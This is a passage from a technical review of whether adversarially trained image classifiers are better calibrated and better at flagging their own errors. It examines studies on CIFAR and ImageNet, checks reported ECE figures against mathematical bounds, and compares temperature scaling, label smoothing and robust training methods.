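The figures below are accuracy minus confidence, so positive values mean underconfidence. This is the reverse of the worked calibration example at the start of the report. The paper's printed formula is confidence minus accuracy, but its text describes positive values as underconfidence. The tables match the text, because their values fall when an attack raises confidence.

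| Networks | Attack that raises confidence | No attack | Attack that lowers confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, average of 15 | +0.09 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| CIFAR-10, most underconfident | +0.29 | +0.39 | +0.44 |
| ImageNet, average of 8 | −0.08 | +0.12 | +0.23 |
| ImageNet, least underconfident | −0.28 | −0.01 | +0.11 |

Without an attack, 21 of the 23 networks were underconfident, and the other two were overconfident by only 0.01. This signed error is roughly overall accuracy minus overall confidence, and the ordinary ECE is at least as large in magnitude. The most underconfident network classified 85.7% of clean images correctly, with an average confidence of about 47%.

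The direction of the miscalibration matches the theory, but its size often doesn't. In the formula, the gap between truth and report cannot exceed β. The most underconfident network had a gap of 0.39 without an attack, but the attack that lowered confidence moved its signed error by only 0.05. This shift only roughly approximates β, since the attack can also change accuracy. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that other parts of the training also lowered confidence. The 23 networks differ in architecture, training data and loss, and Ledda and colleagues did not include matched standard networks to separate these influences.

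Larger comparisons found similar results. Most of the robust CIFAR-10 networks in *RobustBench* (2020) needed a temperature below 1 to correct their underconfidence, and *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) reports lower confidence in 71 robust networks than in their standard counterparts.

### How far can an attacker move the uncertainty?

An attacker may want to change a network's confidence and leave its answer alone. Raising confidence could get a doubtful case past a human check, while lowering it could flood the people doing the checking with easy cases. Ledda and colleagues measure exposure to both attacks with the uncertainty span, which is the range of entropy an attacker can produce for one input within the perturbation limit:

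$$\text{span}(x)=\max_{\delta\in S}H\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)-\min_{\delta\in S}H\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *H* is entropy and *f*θ(*x*) is the network's class probabilities. In the two-class example, an attacker who can shift the predicted probability of 0.82 by up to 0.1 in either direction can produce any entropy from 0.28 (at 0.92) to 0.59 (at 0.72), a span of 0.31.

To estimate the span, they ran two 150-step PGD attacks, one pushing the output towards complete certainty in the network's current answer and the other towards equal probabilities for all classes. The perturbation limits were the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

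They expected adversarial training to help against both attacks that lower confidence and attacks that raise it. With two classes, entropy is highest at the decision boundary, so a network that prevents an attacker from pushing inputs to the boundary also limits how uncertain the attacker can make it. This argument is weaker with more classes, because an even split between two of ten classes has an entropy of 0.69, far below the maximum of 2.30. For attacks that raise confidence, they argued that an underconfident network starts further from certainty. The attacker then has to raise confidence by more, but this doesn't show that each perturbation has less effect.

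In the experiments, underconfidence acted as a buffer against the attack that raised confidence, and only 9 of the 23 networks were overconfident on average afterward. The attack even brought overall confidence closer to accuracy for many CIFAR-10 networks, and in one the gap shrank from +0.14 to 0.00. The four older ImageNet networks had less of a buffer, and all ended up overconfident, by 0.12 to 0.28.

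The average span ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 on CIFAR-10 and from 1.35 to 2.27 on ImageNet, where entropy can be much higher because there are a thousand classes. The CIFAR-10 range excludes one network with an apparent span of 0.15. Ledda and colleagues considered that result unreliable because the network's design interferes with the gradients that PGD relies on.

The most underconfident network had the smallest reliable span on CIFAR-10, although its robust accuracy, 52.5%, was among the lowest. A small span is therefore weak evidence of useful confidence. A classifier that gave every class the same probability for every input would have a span of zero, but its confidence would carry no information.

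Ledda and colleagues also tested whether entropy could identify images outside the CIFAR-10 classes. They mixed 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with 800 outliers and measured AUROC, the chance that a random outlier has higher entropy than a random CIFAR-10 image. For six robust networks and outliers from ten CIFAR-100 classes, AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.84. When an attacker altered the outliers to raise confidence, AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.68 for five networks and to 0.35 for the sixth, which then tended to be more confident on outliers than on CIFAR-10 images. With handwritten digits as outliers, AUROC varied more between networks, from 0.60 to 0.94, and the same attack lowered it to between 0.54 and 0.91. Most of the adversarially trained networks could therefore still detect altered outliers to some extent, but less well than unaltered ones.

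### Overfitting raises confidence again

The problem with assuming unlimited data shows up in long training runs, where adversarially trained networks are prone to robust overfitting, meaning that robust accuracy keeps rising on the training images while falling on new ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Soften to Defend*, trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes through the data and compared the final version with the most robust version saved during training.

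| | Most robust version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Accuracy under a PGD attack | 50.7% | 41.4% |
| ECE under a PGD attack | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| ECE under an attack that uses no gradients | 0.07 | 0.39 |

The network became more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. An accuracy of about 41% and an ECE of 0.43 imply an average confidence of roughly 84% on attacked images, if nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence. Clean accuracy meanwhile improved slightly, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem. Adversarial training still gave better calibration than standard training on clean images, so a network can be reasonably calibrated on those and still be badly overconfident on attacked ones.

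Yu and colleagues attribute the overfitting to labels that don't fit the attacked images. Each attacked image keeps the original's label with full certainty, even though its true class probabilities may have changed. They found that the gradients grew late in training, as they do when a standard network memorises wrong labels.

Their remedy mixes each label with a running average of the network's own predictions. This almost eliminated the fall in robust accuracy, which was now only from 56.4% to 55.9%, and kept ECE under the PGD attack at about 0.10. Under the gradient-free attack, however, ECE was 0.20 to 0.22, much lower than for the final version of the ordinary network but higher than the 0.07 for its most robust version. Stopping training at the right time may therefore matter as much for calibration as the choice of labels.

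### When should calibration improve?

If adversarial training mainly lowers confidence, its effect on clean calibration should depend on how overconfident the standard network is. Let *g* be the standard network's average confidence minus its accuracy, and let *d* be the amount by which adversarial training reduces that difference. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy too, so *d* is the fall in confidence minus the fall in accuracy. The difference afterwards is *g* − *d*. Calibration should improve if *d* is between 0 and 2*g*, and should improve most when *d* equals *g*. A larger reduction, or any reduction in a network that is already underconfident, should make calibration worse.

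For example, a network with 90% average confidence and 80% accuracy is overconfident by 10 points. If adversarial training lowers its confidence to 75% and its accuracy to 76%, it becomes underconfident by one point, which is a clear improvement. The same drops would take a network that started at 80% for both to 65% confidence and 76% accuracy, making it underconfident by 11 points.

*Calibration Attacks* (2024) provides a small test and a comparison with temperature scaling. It covers ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer, on datasets including CIFAR-100, Caltech-101 (photographs of objects) and GTSRB (German traffic signs).

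| Network and dataset | Standard: confidence minus accuracy | Standard: ECE | Temperature scaling: ECE | Adversarial training: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | +0.035 | 0.052 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| ResNet-50, GTSRB | +0.008 | 0.019 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | −0.030 | 0.035 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | −0.053 | 0.064 | 0.014 | 0.066 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | −0.136 | 0.137 | 0.030 | 0.132 |

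Adversarial training improved calibration substantially only in the network that began clearly overconfident, as predicted. The three underconfident networks were predicted to get worse, but they barely changed. Temperature scaling did at least as well in four of the five cases, because it can raise confidence as well as lower it. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet-50 was also more accurate with temperature scaling (88.0%) than with adversarial training (79.0%).

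Adversarial training left the same ResNet-50 better calibrated than temperature scaling did under an attack that lowered confidence in right answers and raised it in wrong ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) under attack was 0.43 with adversarial training and 0.64 with temperature scaling, both too high for the probabilities to be very useful.

Calibration can also improve because accuracy rises. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested networks on CIFAR-10 images degraded by noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as compression. They trained with a perturbation limit of only 1/255, which lowered accuracy on undegraded images by less than two percentage points.

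| Training | Accuracy on degraded images | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6% | 16.6% | 11.3% |
| Adversarial | 82.7% | 10.8% | 6.7% |

Adversarial training alone reduced ECE about as much as temperature scaling alone, and combining them reduced it further. The improvement from adversarial training probably came from higher accuracy, not lower confidence. If nearly all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence rose from about 91% with standard training to 93% with adversarial training, while accuracy rose by eight points, which narrowed the gap between the two. That would also explain why adversarial training still helped after temperature scaling, which cannot make a network more accurate.

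On degraded images from a hundred ImageNet classes, the same kind of training raised accuracy by only 0.2 points and increased ECE from 10.0% to 12.4%. A version that limited the total length of the perturbation, instead of the change to each pixel, raised accuracy by 0.9 points and reduced ECE to 9.4%.

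## Are adversarially trained image classifiers better calibrated?

Published comparisons give conflicting answers. On CIFAR-10, one study reports an average ECE of 0.67 for standard networks and 0.19 for robust ones. On ImageNet, another finds slightly worse calibration after adversarial training. The results differ mainly because the studies measure calibration differently and use different standard networks as baselines. Other research has found that predictions tend to be overconfident on images that are easy to attack. Because this research compares images rather than training methods, it doesn't show whether adversarial training improves calibration.

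### Easily attacked images and overconfidence

Qin and colleagues studied standard networks on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accuracy), CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and ImageNet (77.7%). For each test image, they used an attack to search for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They then sorted the images by the length of that perturbation into ten equal groups, from the easiest to attack to the hardest.

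Accuracy and confidence both rose from the group of images that was easiest to attack to the group that was hardest. Confidence was higher than accuracy in every group on all three datasets, but the gap was generally largest for the easily attacked images and close to zero for the hardest ones. ImageNet was a partial exception, because its most easily attacked tenth was fairly well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's larger training set may have reduced overfitting.

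Robustness and calibration are connected through the decision boundary. If a small perturbation changes a network's prediction, the image lies close to the boundary, where its confidence should be low. Overfitted networks are often confident there anyway. Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times and found that the predicted probabilities varied most between runs for easily attacked images. High confidence on such an image therefore seems to depend partly on chance differences between training runs.

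All of this evidence compares images within one network, so it helps locate overconfident predictions but doesn't show that a robust network would be better calibrated than a standard one. After adversarial training, an attacker needs a larger perturbation for most images, but some tenth of the images will still be the easiest to attack, and the robust network's confidence on those could be too high or too low.

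Lowering confidence across all images may not improve calibration either. Suppose a network has 85% confidence and 70% accuracy on the half of its images that are easily attacked, and 99% confidence and accuracy on the other half. Its ECE is 0.075. Lowering confidence by 10 points on every image leaves the network overconfident by 5 points on the first half and makes it underconfident by 10 points on the second, so the ECE is still 0.075. Lowering confidence by 15 points on only the first half would reduce the ECE to zero.

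### Softer labels for easily attacked images

Qin and colleagues designed a training method that makes this kind of targeted correction. It builds on label smoothing, which replaces a fully certain label with a softer one. If *p* is the original label, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, the smoothed label is

$$\tilde{p}=(1-\epsilon)\,p+\frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

where *K* is the number of classes and ε here sets the amount of smoothing, not the size of a perturbation. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the right class gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Log loss on that label is lowest when the network gives the right class a probability of 0.91, so the network no longer gains by becoming ever more certain.

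Ordinary label smoothing uses the same ε for every image. Qin and colleagues' version, adaptive label smoothing, sorts the training images into ten groups by how easy they are to attack and gives each group its own ε. Trying just five values for each group would mean almost ten million combinations, so the method adjusts the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it compares confidence with accuracy on held-out images from the same group, and updates the label value of the right class:

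$$\tilde{p}_r\leftarrow\tilde{p}_r-\alpha\,(\text{conf}_r-\text{acc}_r)$$

Here *r* is the group and α sets the speed of adjustment. If confidence is 0.90, accuracy is 0.80 and α is 0.1, the label value falls from 1.00 to 0.99. It keeps falling while the group is overconfident, rises again if the group becomes underconfident, and stays between 1/*K* and 1.

Qin and colleagues rank the training images by attacking a standard network of the same architecture once, before the main training begins. Ranking them by confidence would not work, because an overfitted network is close to 100% confident on nearly all of its training images.

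On all three datasets, adaptive smoothing improved calibration more than earlier label-smoothing methods. The advantage was clearest on images that differed from the training distribution, which fits earlier evidence that easily attacked images are often outliers. The method also made predictions more stable between training runs and further improved the calibration of ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks.

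This method trains the network on unperturbed images and uses the attack only to help choose their labels. The improvement therefore comes from knowing which images are easy to attack, and it doesn't show how training a network to resist attacks affects calibration.

### 71 robust networks and their standard counterparts

Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues made that comparison on a large scale in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*. They took 71 robust networks from RobustBench (49 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet). For the CIFAR datasets, they trained a standard network with each architecture. For ImageNet, they used standard networks that others had released.

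They tested the networks on unperturbed images and under two attacks. One was PGD, which uses the network's gradients. The other was the Square attack, which makes random changes within the perturbation limit until the answer changes. The averages they report for CIFAR-10 seem to show a very large benefit:

| Images | Standard networks: reported ECE | Robust networks: reported ECE |
|---|---|---|
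| Unperturbed | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| PGD attack | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Square attack | 0.66 | 0.21 |

The networks in each pair share an architecture but often differ in other ways. Some robust networks were trained on extra images that their counterparts were not. In 10 of the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs, the robust network was more accurate on unperturbed images, which is unusual for adversarial training. Standard accuracy also varied for the same architecture, with one 28-layer design reaching about 95% in some pairs and 88% in others. Differences in calibration may therefore reflect the data and the training recipe as well as the attacks.

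A bigger problem is that 0.67 is too high to be an ordinary ECE for these networks.

### Why 0.67 cannot be an ordinary ECE

In a bin where the network is overconfident, the gap between confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the bin's error rate, because confidence cannot exceed 1. In a bin where it is underconfident, the gap cannot exceed 1 minus the confidence, because accuracy cannot exceed 1 either. Adding up the bins gives a limit for any classifier:

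$$\text{ECE}\le(1-\text{accuracy})+(1-\text{average confidence})$$

The standard network's accuracy averaged 92% over the 49 CIFAR-10 pairs and was between 86% and 96% in 47 of them. At that average accuracy, an average ECE of 0.67 is possible only if average confidence is below about 41%. But Grabinski and colleagues describe the standard networks as highly confident in both their right and wrong answers. If average confidence was 95%, the average ECE could be at most 0.13. A network that is 86% accurate and overconfident in every bin cannot have an ECE above 0.14, even if its confidence is always 100%.

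The ECE figures measured under attack suggest the same problem. When PGD makes nearly every answer wrong, the ordinary ECE is close to average confidence, so it should rise steeply for a network that is accurate and well calibrated without the attack. But the reported average ECE for standard networks rises only from 0.67 to 0.68.

A different version of the metric doesn't easily explain the 0.67. Grabinski and colleagues define a family of calibration errors that raise each gap to a power *p* before averaging and then take the *p*th root, but they don't give the *p* used for the reported figures. The ordinary ECE uses *p* = 1. Using *p* = 2 gives large gaps more weight, but overconfident networks with an average accuracy of 92% could still average at most about 0.28. Another possibility is that the figures are average confidence on wrong answers. That might be near 0.67 for the standard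 networks, but 0.19 would be implausibly low for the robust ones, since a ten-class network's confidence is never below 0.10. How the 0.67 was computed remains unknown.

The 0.19 for robust networks is easier to believe. If it is an ordinary ECE, at least some of these networks were underconfident, because it is larger than their average error rate of 13%. It also matches the average underconfidence that Ledda and colleagues measured in 15 robust CIFAR-10 networks. The match could be a coincidence, since the same unknown calculation may have produced both the 0.19 and the 0.67.

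If 0.19 is an ordinary ECE, the comparison on unperturbed images probably reverses, with the robust networks worse calibrated than the standard ones because they are too unsure of answers that are usually right. If the standard networks were all overconfident, their accuracies would limit their average ECE to at most 0.08. Two of them had unusually low confidence, but even if their confidence were as low as possible, the group's average could not exceed 0.10.

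### Confidence on wrong answers

Grabinski and colleagues also report that robust networks are less overconfident, and the problem with the 0.67 doesn't affect this result. They define overconfidence as average confidence on wrong answers, and underconfidence as the average shortfall from full confidence on right ones:

$$o=\mathbb{E}[\hat{P}\mid\hat{Y}\neq Y]\qquad u=\mathbb{E}[1-\hat{P}\mid\hat{Y}=Y]$$

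Both are zero only for a classifier that is certain when right and has zero confidence when wrong, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration. A classifier that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its *o* is 0.90.

The measure *o* also falls whenever confidence falls across the board, whether or not that improves calibration. Two invented classifiers with roughly the average accuracies of the CIFAR-10 networks show how this can mislead:

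| | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 87% |
| Average confidence when right | 0.97 | 0.72 |
| Average confidence when wrong (*o*) | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Average confidence overall | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +0.03 | −0.19 |

By the overconfidence measure, the robust classifier is much better, at 0.45 against 0.75. But its overall confidence is 19 points too low, while the standard classifier's is only 3 points too high. The two measures combine into the signed calibration error:

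$$o\times\text{error rate}-u\times\text{accuracy}=\text{average confidence}-\text{accuracy}$$

Few of an accurate network's answers are wrong, so a large fall in *o* changes the left-hand side only slightly. A similar fall in confidence on right answers changes it much more.

Lower confidence on wrong answers can still be useful. A user may prefer the robust classifier in the table if a confident mistake is very harmful and an unnecessary check takes little effort. The classifier would also need to be less confident when it is wrong than when it is right, which is a matter of error ranking, not calibration.

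Grabinski and colleagues draw a more cautious conclusion than their ECE averages suggest. They write that adversarially trained networks are "not always better calibrated than vanilla models especially on clean data", but are consistently less overconfident. This fits the theory that adversarial training lowers confidence. They also found that two architectures, an ensemble and one that rescales the network's internal features, had unusually low confidence with or without adversarial training.

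They warn that ECE is unreliable on CIFAR-100 because accuracy is low. Under the PGD attack on that dataset, the robust networks' average ECE was slightly higher than the standard networks', at 0.23 against 0.22, so even by the reported figures, robust networks aren't better calibrated everywhere.

### 326 ImageNet classifiers

Hesse and colleagues reached a less favourable result with 326 publicly available ImageNet networks. Their "calibration error" is the geometric mean of the ordinary ECE and a class-wise error. For each of the thousand classes, the class-wise error compares the probability the network gives that class with how often the class is correct.

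The combined errors are not comparable with an ordinary ECE. They are very small, because most of the thousand class probabilities are close to zero for any given image, and so are most of the class-wise gaps. For example, a network with an ECE of 0.04 and a class-wise error of 0.0001 has a combined error of 0.002. The combined error can also rank networks differently from ECE. A second network with an ECE of 0.03 and a class-wise error of 0.0004 has a lower ECE but a higher combined error, at about 0.0035.

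In the 11 matched pairs where adversarial training lowered accuracy, it also raised average calibration error, from 0.0056 to 0.0068. The increase was significant only at *p* < 0.2, not at the usual *p* < 0.05, so it is weak evidence of harm. Hesse and colleagues call it a trend in one place, which seems fair, but elsewhere they say more firmly that adversarial training impairs calibration across a broad set of networks.

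Grouping their individual results by architecture shows where the rise comes from:

| Architecture | Pairs | Standard: accuracy | Adversarial: accuracy | Standard: calibration error | Adversarial: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNets | 2 | 77% | 66% | 0.0022 | 0.0032 |
| ConvNeXts | 6 | 84% | 76% | 0.0078 | 0.0074 |
| Transformers | 3 | 82% | 76% | 0.0036 | 0.0079 |

The three transformer pairs account for almost all of the increase. Across the eight convolutional pairs, a rise for the ResNets and a fall for the newer ConvNeXts almost cancel out.

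The effect of adversarial training also seems to depend on how well calibrated the standard network was. The ConvNeXts started out relatively poorly calibrated and improved slightly on average, while the transformers started out much better calibrated and got worse. After adversarial training, both groups had nearly the same error. This fits with adversarial training having no fixed effect on calibration, but the combined error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so we can't tell whether confidence moved in the expected direction. Two of the standard ConvNeXts also each appear in two pairs, so the sample is smaller than the number of pairs suggests.

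Other training choices had clearer effects. Training on a larger version of ImageNet nearly halved calibration error, from 0.0048 to 0.0026 across 14 pairs of convolutional networks and from 0.0046 to 0.0027 across 16 pairs of transformers. Both differences were significant at *p* < 0.05.

Across all 326 networks, robustness and calibration error had a rank correlation of only 0.07 (*p* = 0.23). This is weak evidence about adversarial training itself, because only about a dozen of the networks used it. Many of the others also looked robust only because the attacks were fairly weak. For instance, 19 standard networks trained with a long modern recipe kept 47% of their accuracy under those attacks, compared with 52% for the adversarially trained networks. Under the stronger AutoAttack, the figures were 5% and 68%. When Hesse and colleagues repeated the correlations with AutoAttack, their statistically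 significant findings did not change.

### The same robust networks against different baselines

Hesse and colleagues also tried to reproduce the earlier result with a similar set of ImageNet networks. This time they used the ordinary ECE to compare standard versions of ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and Wide ResNet-50-2 with robust versions that another group had released. The average ECE was 0.27 for the standard networks and 0.09 for the robust ones, so adversarial training now appeared to improve calibration greatly. They concluded that the earlier finding holds for networks like these but not for a more varied set.

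The variety of networks cannot fully explain the reversal, because two of the three architectures also appear in the 11 pairs, with robust versions from the same group. In those pairs, calibration error rose from 0.0021 to 0.0037 for ResNet-50 and from 0.0023 to 0.0027 for Wide ResNet-50-2. The change of metric could in principle explain the reversal. But if the average ECEs in the reproduction are typical of these two networks, the class-wise error must have risen between four and ten times while ECE fell by two thirds, which seems unlikely.

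A difference in the standard networks is more plausible. Many sets of weights are available for a popular architecture like ResNet-50, and they come from different training recipes. Hesse and colleagues don't say which standard weights they used in the reproduction. However, they report ordinary ECEs for other ResNets in a separate check on longer training:

| ImageNet networks | Average ECE |
|---|---|
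| Five standard ResNets, conventional training | 0.040 |
| The same five architectures, newer recipe, 600 passes through the data | 0.085 |
| The same five architectures, newer recipe, 300 passes through the data | 0.103 |
| Three robust ResNets | 0.088 |
| Three standard ResNets in the reproduction | 0.272 |

The five conventional networks include a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50. If the reproduction had used the same weights for those two, the Wide ResNet alone would need an ECE of at least 0.62 to bring the average up to 0.272. That is implausible, because its combined error in the main comparison is almost the same as ResNet-50's, so the reproduction probably used at least some different weights.

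Some of the standard networks in the reproduction were probably underconfident too. Their reported average ECE was 0.272. If they had all been overconfident at every confidence level, their average ECE could not have exceeded their average error rate, which is about 25% for these three architectures with conventional weights. If the reproduction used newer, more accurate weights, that limit would be even lower.

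If adversarial training mainly lowers confidence, it should make an underconfident network's calibration worse. So when a robust network is better calibrated than an underconfident standard one, the reason may be some other difference in training, such as older data augmentation or a different loss, rather than the attacks.

The ImageNet baseline in *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* is uncertain for a similar reason. The paper lists the standard ResNet-50's accuracy as 76.1% in one table and 80.4% in another. Hesse and colleagues report almost the same two accuracies for a conventional ResNet-50 and one trained with the newer recipe. The lower ECE of the paper's robust ImageNet networks could therefore depend on which weights were used as the baseline.

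The three robust ResNets have an average ECE of 0.088. They look much better calibrated than the standard networks in the reproduction and much worse calibrated than conventional networks. They are about as well calibrated as networks trained with the newer recipe. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of adversarial training on calibration because none of them uses a standard network trained with the same data, augmentation, loss and training length.

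### Attacked and corrupted images

The evidence is stronger for images attacked with PGD. A standard network gets almost all of them wrong, often with high confidence, so its ECE must be high. The reported averages of 0.68 for standard networks and 0.27 for robust ones are plausible as ordinary ECEs, unlike the figure for unperturbed images. Much of the improvement comes from accuracy, since robust networks classify more of the attacked images correctly and their confidence is therefore justified more often. An ECE of 0.27 is still poor, and PGD closely resembles the attacks that these networks were trained to resist.

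The Square attack is less informative. Standard networks were at least as accurate as robust ones under this attack on the CIFAR datasets, which suggests that Grabinski and colleagues used a fairly weak version. The 0.66 they report for standard networks on CIFAR-10 may therefore have the same problem as the 0.67 for unperturbed images.

They also tested CIFAR-10 images with corruptions such as fog and changes in contrast or colour saturation. Robust networks were generally much less confident than standard ones in their wrong answers. This again shows lower confidence, but not necessarily better calibration, because the measure excludes confidence in right answers.

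Kireev and colleagues' ECE results on degraded images are more useful here because ECE also covers correct answers. ECE improved clearly on CIFAR-10 but not consistently on ImageNet.

### What temperature scaling would change

Neither of the two large comparisons fits a temperature to each network before measuring calibration, so much of the difference they report could come from average confidence, which temperature scaling can correct. Scaling would probably remove much of the robust networks' underconfidence. It would also help standard networks that are overconfident, or that a modern training recipe has made underconfident.

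Suppose an adversarially trained network has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 because its confidence is consistently too low, and a standard network has an ECE of 0.05 because its confidence is slightly too high. If temperature scaling lowers both to 0.02, adversarial training has neither improved nor worsened calibration on unperturbed images after this correction, but it has probably made the network less accurate.

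*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* describes the effect of adversarial training on uncertainty as underexplored. It introduces a benchmark with some of the missing controls, standardising architectures, data augmentation, attacks and metrics across clean, attacked and corrupted images. Standardising augmentation would address one of the main doubts about the ResNet baselines.

Kireev and colleagues provide the clearest evidence so far that adversarial training can improve calibration in a way that temperature scaling cannot. In their experiments, it still improved calibration on degraded CIFAR-10 images after each network was given its own temperature. But the usual perturbation limit for robust CIFAR-10 networks is eight times larger than theirs and reduces accuracy much more, so those networks may not show the same benefit.

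## Do robust image classifiers know better when they are wrong?

Poor calibration matters less if a classifier's wrong answers have lower confidence than its right ones, because a confidence threshold can then filter them out. On clean images, adversarially trained networks tend to be slightly worse than standard networks at separating right answers from wrong ones by confidence. Under attack they appear to be far better, but the size of that advantage depends on how the evaluators ran the attack and which answers they compared.

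### Clean images

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, by Grabinski and colleagues, reports the AUROC for six CIFAR-10 networks. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Network | Training | Clean | PGD attack | Square attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Standard | 0.896 | 0.094 | 0.835 |
| PreActResNet-18, modified pooling | Adversarial | 0.890 | 0.983 | 0.992 |
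| PreActResNet-18 | Adversarial | 0.852 | 0.959 | 0.973 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Standard | 0.933 | 0.278 | 0.908 |
| WideResNet-28-10, learned activation functions | Adversarial | 0.897 | 0.976 | 0.988 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Adversarial | 0.885 | 0.964 | 0.982 |

Each standard network had the highest clean AUROC for its architecture. Two of the robust networks also have altered designs, so the other two are fairer comparisons. Their AUROCs were 0.044 and 0.048 lower than the standard networks'. The average difference across all the CIFAR networks was small. On ImageNet, the standard network was again the best at separating its errors on clean images from its correct predictions.

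A robust network also has more errors to catch. On clean images, the robust WideResNet with the unaltered design was 89.7% accurate and its standard counterpart 95.1%, so the robust network made about twice as many errors. It also ranked them less well.

Lower accuracy doesn't by itself imply a lower AUROC. Galil and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.03 between accuracy and AUROC across 523 ImageNet classifiers. AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88. The network with the lowest AUROC, an EfficientNet-V2-XL, could not reach 95% accuracy no matter how few images it answered, while a less accurate vision transformer exceeded 95% whenever it answered fewer than half of the images.

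Galil and colleagues also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one training technique. Adversarial training improved AUROC and ECE less than knowledge distillation did, in which one network learns to match another's output probabilities. They plot the effect of adversarial training but don't state its size. The adversarially trained networks in that comparison come from two methods that differ from ordinary PGD training. One, by Xie and colleagues, uses attacked images mainly to raise accuracy on clean images, and the other, by Tramèr and colleagues, trains on attacks computed against other networks. The result is therefore weak evidence about networks trained to withstand strong attacks.

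Distillation almost always raised AUROC, but Galil and colleagues do not determine why. One possibility is that a teacher's probabilities show which images are ambiguous, whereas ordinary labels treat every image as equally certain. But students improved greatly even when the teacher was much worse than they were at ranking its own errors, so the gain can't come simply from copying the teacher's ability to detect errors. Pruned networks, made by removing parts of a larger network, also outperformed the originals that served as their teachers, while pruning alone brought no such improvement.

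### Corrupted and attacked images

In Grabinski and colleagues' study, the confidence scores of robust networks tended to separate correct from incorrect predictions better than those of standard networks on CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur and other corruptions. The robust networks did worse on corruptions that change an image's colours or brightness, such as fog, contrast and saturation. Grabinski and colleagues also describe the two groups as equally able to detect errors on corrupted images, so any overall advantage is probably small.

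The differences under PGD are very large. An AUROC of 0.094 means that a wrong answer had higher confidence than a right one about 91% of the time, so a confidence threshold would mostly let the wrong answers through. PGD keeps raising the loss after the answer has changed, which in a standard network often produces near-certain wrong answers. The Square attack stops as soon as the answer changes, so its images tend to lie just across the decision boundary, where confidence is low, and even the standard networks could detect many of the errors.

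Grabinski and colleagues don't say which comparison produced the figures under attack in the AUROC table. They use two elsewhere in the paper. One compares right and wrong answers on attacked images, and the other compares right answers on clean images with wrong answers that an attack caused.

The AUROC can depend heavily on which answers are compared. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on clean images that it classifies correctly, and 0.5 on every attacked image, whether it is right or wrong. Comparing its right answers on clean images with its wrong answers on attacked images gives an AUROC of 1. Comparing right and wrong answers on attacked images alone gives 0.5, which is chance. The network's confidence indicates whether an image has been attacked, but not whether its answer on an attacked image is right.

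### Do more robust networks detect errors better?

Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt compared robust training methods under matched conditions in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026). They trained WideResNet-34-10 and PreActResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested six existing methods and one of their own, each with three random seeds. They included no standard networks, so the benchmark can show which robust methods detect errors best but not whether adversarial training improves error detection.

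Their main measure is AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve. Unlike selective risk, which is the error rate among the answers given, generalised risk is the share of all inputs that the model both answers and gets wrong. AUGRC averages this share over every level of coverage, so lower is better. For a classifier with accuracy *a* and no tied confidences,

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\frac{(1-a)^2}{2}$$

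The right-hand term is the AUGRC with perfect ranking, when the model answers every input it gets right before any that it gets wrong. The left-hand term is how much is added when some errors rank above right answers. A network with 56% accuracy has an AUGRC of at least 0.097, and 0.22 if its confidence ranks its answers no better than chance.

A low AUGRC can therefore come from high accuracy, good ranking or both. Accuracy and AUGRC together determine AUROC, so the formula can separate the two effects. The table applies the formula to the WideResNet results on CIFAR-10 with basic augmentation. AUGRC is multiplied by 100, as in the paper, and the AUROC values are approximate because they come from averages over three runs.

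| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | AUGRC under AutoAttack | AUROC, clean | AUROC, corrupted | AUROC, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.32 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Original with AWP | 85.3% | 53.6% | 11.64 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| TRADES | 84.5% | 52.9% | 12.82 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.26 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
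| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.27 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| TRADES-EMFF | 85.0% | 50.4% | 14.03 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| EV-AT (their own) | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.70 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) also trains the network against small harmful changes to its weights. IKL-AT resembles TRADES but uses another measure of the difference between outputs on clean and attacked images. TRADES-EMFF adds an explicit model of uncertainty.

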